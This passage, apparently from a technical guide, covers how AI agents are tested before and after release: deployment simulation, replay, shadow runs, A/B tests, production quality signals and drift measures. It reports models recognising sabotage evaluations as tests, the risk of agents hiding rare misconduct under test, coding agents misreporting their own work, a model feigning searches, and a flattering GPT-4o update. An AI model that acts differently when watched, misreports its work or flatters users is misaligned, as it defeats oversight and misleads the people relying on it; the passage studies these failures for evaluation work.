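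In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute gave models chances to sabotage safety research. On the same scenarios with reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. These models are about a year old.

The same study separates two things that can reveal a test to a model, the task and the environment around it. Souly and colleagues rebuilt Claude Code's tools and prompts, had another model play the user and the tools, and ran ordinary coding tasks taken from the institute's own work. When models saw a record of one of these simulated sessions next to a real one, most did no better than guessing which was the test, and the best picked correctly 62% of the time. The models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios. A realistic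 environment therefore removes many of the clues, but an unusual task can still make a model suspect a test.

Neither study measured whether recognising a test raises an agent's success on ordinary tasks, so teams have no figure for correcting their scores. The effect matters most for rare misconduct, which an agent could hide entirely by being slightly more cautious during a test.

### Building tests from real traffic

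One way to avoid artificial test questions is to start from real conversations. Williams and colleagues' method, deployment simulation, works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details.
2. Cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Count each kind of misbehaviour in the responses, and use the rate as a forecast.
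5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. Across several releases, the typical forecast from the simulations was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15. When the rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time.

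For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate on average than a forecast that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, and that simpler forecast did better in 9 of 20 categories. The simulation was more useful where rates changed a lot. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it were searching. The simulation's forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2.

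Williams and colleagues split the forecast errors into the effect of the test environment and the effect of a changed mix of requests. For the first, they ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and compared the results with its real behaviour there. For the second, they compared GPT-5.4's responses to conversations from its own period with its responses to conversations from GPT-5.2's period. The environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

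This is encouraging, since engineers can improve an environment more easily than they can predict what customers will ask next year. But all four deployments used similar chat models. When OpenAI based its forecasts on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI reports that these forecasts were worst where current use differs most from those older chats, especially in technical and agentic work.

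An agent's environment includes its tools. Letting an unreleased agent act on real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI had a model simulate the tools' replies. A judge model then tried to tell the real ending of a session from a simulated one. When the simulator had no extra help, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool replies and read-only access to live services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. OpenAI had tuned the simulator's and the judge's instructions over eight rounds, and both models were GPT-5.4, so a different judge might find more differences.

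The method also tests only a single response, not a whole session, and it can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

### The stages of a release

No test before release covers every difference, so careful teams release in stages.

| Stage | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Regression suite | The return of known failures | Failures for which nobody has written a task |
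| Replay of recorded sessions | Different responses to real past requests | How users and tools would have reacted to the new agent |
| Shadow run | Crashes, delays, costs and unusual actions on current requests | Customers' reactions and the effects of real actions |
| Small share of traffic | Real reactions and outcomes | Rare failures, and slow ones |
| Gradual expansion | Rarer failures, and problems caused by load | Harm that takes longer to appear than the expansion lasts |

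*Rollback*, a return to the previous version, has to be possible at every stage that involves real customers.

### Replay, and why it breaks

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of replay. An engineer can step through a record without running anything, run a new model with the recorded tool results, or rerun the original plan on live systems. Results from the last kind are hard to interpret because the systems may have changed since the recording.

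*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that records the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision. In a full replay, every step returns its recorded output, so the replay costs nothing and gives the same result every time. But the tools' code never runs, so a full replay can't show whether a repair to that code works. In a *cut-point replay*, the engineer chooses some steps to run with new code and takes the rest from the record.

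In one of Chawla and Koul's examples, an agent read a request for about $1,000 of shares as a request for 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Their cut-point test gives the agent's recorded mistake to the repaired trading tool and passes if the tool blocks the sale. In all six of their incidents, the old code failed this test and the repaired code passed it, while both failed a full replay. Chawla and Koul then introduced 192 small faults into the repaired tools. Only 82 changed what a tool did with the recorded input. The tests caught 51 of those 82, and none of the other 31 let the unsafe action through.

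This shows that the mechanism works, but not how many real incidents a team could turn into tests. Chawla and Koul wrote all six incidents themselves, each has only three steps, and fixed outputs replace the model.

Cut-point replay suits a change to a tool, because everything before the tool call stays the same. A new model or prompt may change the agent's behavior from the first step onward, and then the recording no longer fits. In the lamp task, the old agent refunded the $45 April order and the customer complained. Suppose a new agent asks which lamp broke. The recording has no answer, and the customer's next message is a complaint about a refund the new agent never made. Likewise, a recorded lookup of the April order is useless to an agent that looks up the March one. Chronicle stops with an error if a recorded step occurs more or fewer times than before, but it doesn't detect when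 the same steps occur in a different order.

One solution is to test only the next response, as OpenAI does. Another is to replace the recorded user with a simulated one. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) uses a model to work out from each recording what the developer wanted, what prompted each wish and what would have satisfied it. For example, if the real developer objected to an early commit, the simulated one objects only if the new agent also commits early.

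Kim and colleagues tested whether a simulated user reacts realistically by replaying 89 sessions with two versions of an agent. One had instructions to repeat the actions the developer had objected to, and the other to avoid them. If the simulated user is realistic, the second agent should do better. It won 66.3% of the comparisons, where chance would give 50%. With a simulator restricted to the developer's recorded messages, it won 55.6%, which isn't clearly better than chance.

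The new simulator still made many mistakes, and in 52% of replays it asked for work that the real developer had never requested. The simulator with recorded messages often had nothing suitable to send, and in 96% of replays it simply accepted the agent's work or told it to continue at least once. Simulated users allow longer replays, but the results aren't reliable evidence of what the customer would have done.

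### Shadow runs and live traffic

In a *shadow run*, the production system sends a copy of each new request to both versions, but the customer sees only the old version's reply. The new version can look up orders, but when it tries to change something, the system records the attempt without carrying it out. The team can then compare the refunds each version would have paid on today's requests.

In a shadow run, the customer answers only the old version's replies, so once the two versions' replies differ, the new version has to start again from each real message. Because shadow runs also block actions, the return tool may report success while the order still appears as "delivered", and the new version may then try again or tell the customer that something went wrong. To avoid this, the shadow system needs a temporary copy of the database where the change takes effect. Shadow runs also roughly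 double the model bill for the traffic they cover.

The next stage is an *A/B test*, which gives the new version to a small group of real customers and compares them with other customers in the same period, not with last week's. The team should assign customers at random and keep each one on the same version. Cursor uses live experiments alongside its own suite because some output looks correct to a grader but feels worse to a developer. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reports that Datadog added this kind of comparison to its monitoring product in November 2026.

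A live experiment can still mislead if it measures only what users like. In 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Tests before release had looked good, and the small group who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the favourable numbers over these testers' judgement.

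Small groups also miss rare failures. If a service has 10,000 sessions a day and gives 1% of them to the new version, a failure that occurs once in 1,000 sessions has a 10% chance of appearing on the first day. If the new version gets 25% of sessions, the chance is 92%. A rollout stage can also be too short. A 45-minute stage couldn't have revealed Anthropic's reasoning bug, however many people took part, because no session would have been idle for an hour.

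Expanding a release can also reveal faults that depend on load, such as rate limits or an empty warm pool. But the team has to keep measuring after the last stage, because a release can reach every customer safely and become harmful later, as the 2025 routing fault did when Anthropic changed its load balancing.

A team can roll back quickly only if it has kept the old model available and made sure the old agent harness can read sessions and notes saved by the new one. Rollback doesn't undo refunds already issued or emails already sent. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt on a Sunday night to reduce the harm, then began a full rollback the next day. Anthropic's three changes were live for 34, 15 and 4 days, so finding a problem can take far longer than reversing it.

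### Measuring quality without a correct answer

In a test, the grader can check the agent's work against a known correct outcome, but in production nobody has written down the correct outcome for each customer's order, so the team has to rely on indirect signs of whether the agent succeeded.

User corrections are the quickest sign that test results aren't holding in production. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a model to search 20,574 coding sessions for places where a developer objected to what the agent had done, and found 16,118 such places. In 38% of them the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 23% it had misreported its own work. The chat log showed the problem being resolved in only 9% of cases, and in nine out of ten of those the developer had to correct the agent. Other problems may also have been resolved, since a developer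 can edit the code directly or reject it without comment, and neither appears in a chat log.

Corrections are also a normal part of working with an agent. In Baumann and colleagues' Claude Code sessions, developers interrupted the agent or objected to its work on half of all prompts, yet a model judge gave 87.5% of all sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. A team therefore can't learn much from a 50% correction rate alone. The rate is useful for comparing two versions of an agent with similar users and requests. Even then, a lower rate can mean that the agent has improved or that users have stopped checking its work.

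The share of agent-written code that reaches a commit is also ambiguous. Baumann and colleagues found that this share was 59.4% overall, 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything, and 55.9% where people and agents both contributed. Yet an automatic security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the first group, compared with 0.15 in the second. Less careful review could plausibly explain both differences, so a higher share doesn't necessarily mean the agent wrote better code alone. A later revert is stronger evidence of a fault, though it may take weeks to appear.

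For a refund agent, the equivalent is a reopened ticket. A ticket that closed yesterday has had less time to reopen than one that closed last month, so the team should compare tickets at the same age, for example by the share that reopen within seven days of closing. It should also count customers who contact the shop again through another channel, though neither figure includes customers who give up.

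Complaints and ratings reveal problems nobody predicted, and they led to the discovery of both Anthropic incidents. But they come mostly from people with strong feelings, so the share of bad ratings is a poor estimate of the share of bad sessions.

The most direct way to estimate how well an agent works in production is to have people read a random sample of sessions, including those with no complaint, and check the final state of the order or the code. A model judge can score the rest, but its error rate can change with a new agent, so people have to review sessions from both the old and new versions. The team also has to arrange access to the sessions in advance. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, which protected users but slowed the search for bugs.

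### Telling a change in requests from a fall in quality

Suppose a shop's success rate, estimated from human labels, falls from 88% in March to 72.5% in April:

| | Share of requests, March | Success, March | Share of requests, April | Success, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | 80% | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Exchanges | 20% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| All requests | 100% | 88% | 100% | 72.5% |

Most of the fall comes from the larger share of exchanges, which were already harder. If the agent had kept its March success rates in April, it would have succeeded in 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5% of requests. The change in requests therefore accounts for 10.5 points, and the agent's worse handling of exchanges for the other 5. In general:

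change in success = Σ (new share − old share) × old rate + Σ new share × (new rate − old rate)

Σ means a sum over all request types. The first sum is the effect of the mix and the second is the effect of quality.

The team could also apply April's success rates to March's mix, which gives 86%, a fall in quality of only 2 points. Both calculations are correct. The first measures how much the decline affected April's customers, and the second measures how much the same decline would have affected March's customers, when exchanges were rarer.

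A change in the mix of requests can also hide a decline. If returns had grown to 95% of requests while success fell to 92% for returns and 50% for exchanges, the overall success rate would have been 89.9%. It would have risen by almost two points even though the agent had got worse at both tasks.

Comparing two months by request type works only if the types describe what the customer asked for. Sorting sessions by what the agent did, such as "refund paid", would let the agent's mistakes affect the categories. The same classifier should label both months, and a growing "other" category suggests that customers are asking for something new. Requests can also become harder within a type, for example if more exchanges involve two orders. Running the old version on a random part of the same traffic avoids this problem because both versions receive the same mix of requests.

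### The evidence for drift frameworks

Several researchers have proposed measures of drift. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) introduces an Agent Stability Index that combines 12 measures, including the similarity of answers, the choice of tools, agreement between agents and how often people step in. An agent counts as drifting when its index stays below 0.75 for three periods in a row. Rath reports that the success rate falls from 87.3% to 50.6% in drifting systems.

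These figures come from 847 simulated workflows with synthetic labels, so they reflect the simulation's assumptions. The very small p-values show only that the simulation produced a consistent difference. The index also measures change more than quality. It compares each workflow with its first 20 interactions, so if customers began requesting exchanges instead of returns, a good agent would choose different tools and its score would fall. An agent that made the same mistake from the first day would look stable on most of the measures.

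Pandey's framework has similar problems. It looks for signs such as incomplete tool replies and a shrinking variety of outputs, and Pandey tested it on synthetic records made to contain those signs. In one experiment accuracy stays between 86% and 88% because Pandey set it there, so an accuracy monitor's failure to raise an alarm proves nothing about real systems. Entropy should fall as outputs become less varied, but in Pandey's results it is higher in a later week with only eight kinds of output (0.973) than in the first healthy week with 20 (0.965). Pandey acknowledges that the experiments use no production data and that the alarm thresholds need tuning for each system.

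Some of the ideas are still useful. For example, counting incomplete tool replies takes little effort and would have exposed the failing profile service. But neither paper shows that its framework would detect a real decline early without raising many false alarms. A better test would run each framework on logs from a known incident, such as the 15 days of Anthropic's reasoning bug, and on logs from several normal months. Until someone does that, success rates within request types and human review of a random sample are a more reliable basis for alarms.

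### Returning failures to the suite

When monitoring finds a failure, the team saves the session and the state of its tools before the logs expire, then turns the failure into a task that the faulty version of the agent fails and the repaired version passes.

A task to test for Anthropic's reasoning bug would start some work, move the clock forward by more than an hour and continue for several turns. Checking only the finished code might miss the bug, because a capable agent can recover from lost reasoning and still pass. Another grader should check that each request to the model still contains the reasoning from the turns since the pause.

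The evaluation that showed the 3% drop from the length limit should be in the set that runs on every prompt change, with enough tasks to detect a drop of that size again. The effort setting needs a live experiment in which some users start with each option. The tests had already measured the trade-off, but a task with a right answer can't show which option users prefer.

As the team adds failures to the regression suite, the suite becomes less like ordinary traffic. If it contains 60 tasks about disputed refunds and two about simple returns, its success rate doesn't estimate how many customers get the right result. To estimate that, the team should keep a separate random sample of recent requests and replace it regularly. It should also remove or correct old tasks when the shop's policy changes, or agents that follow the new rules will fail them.
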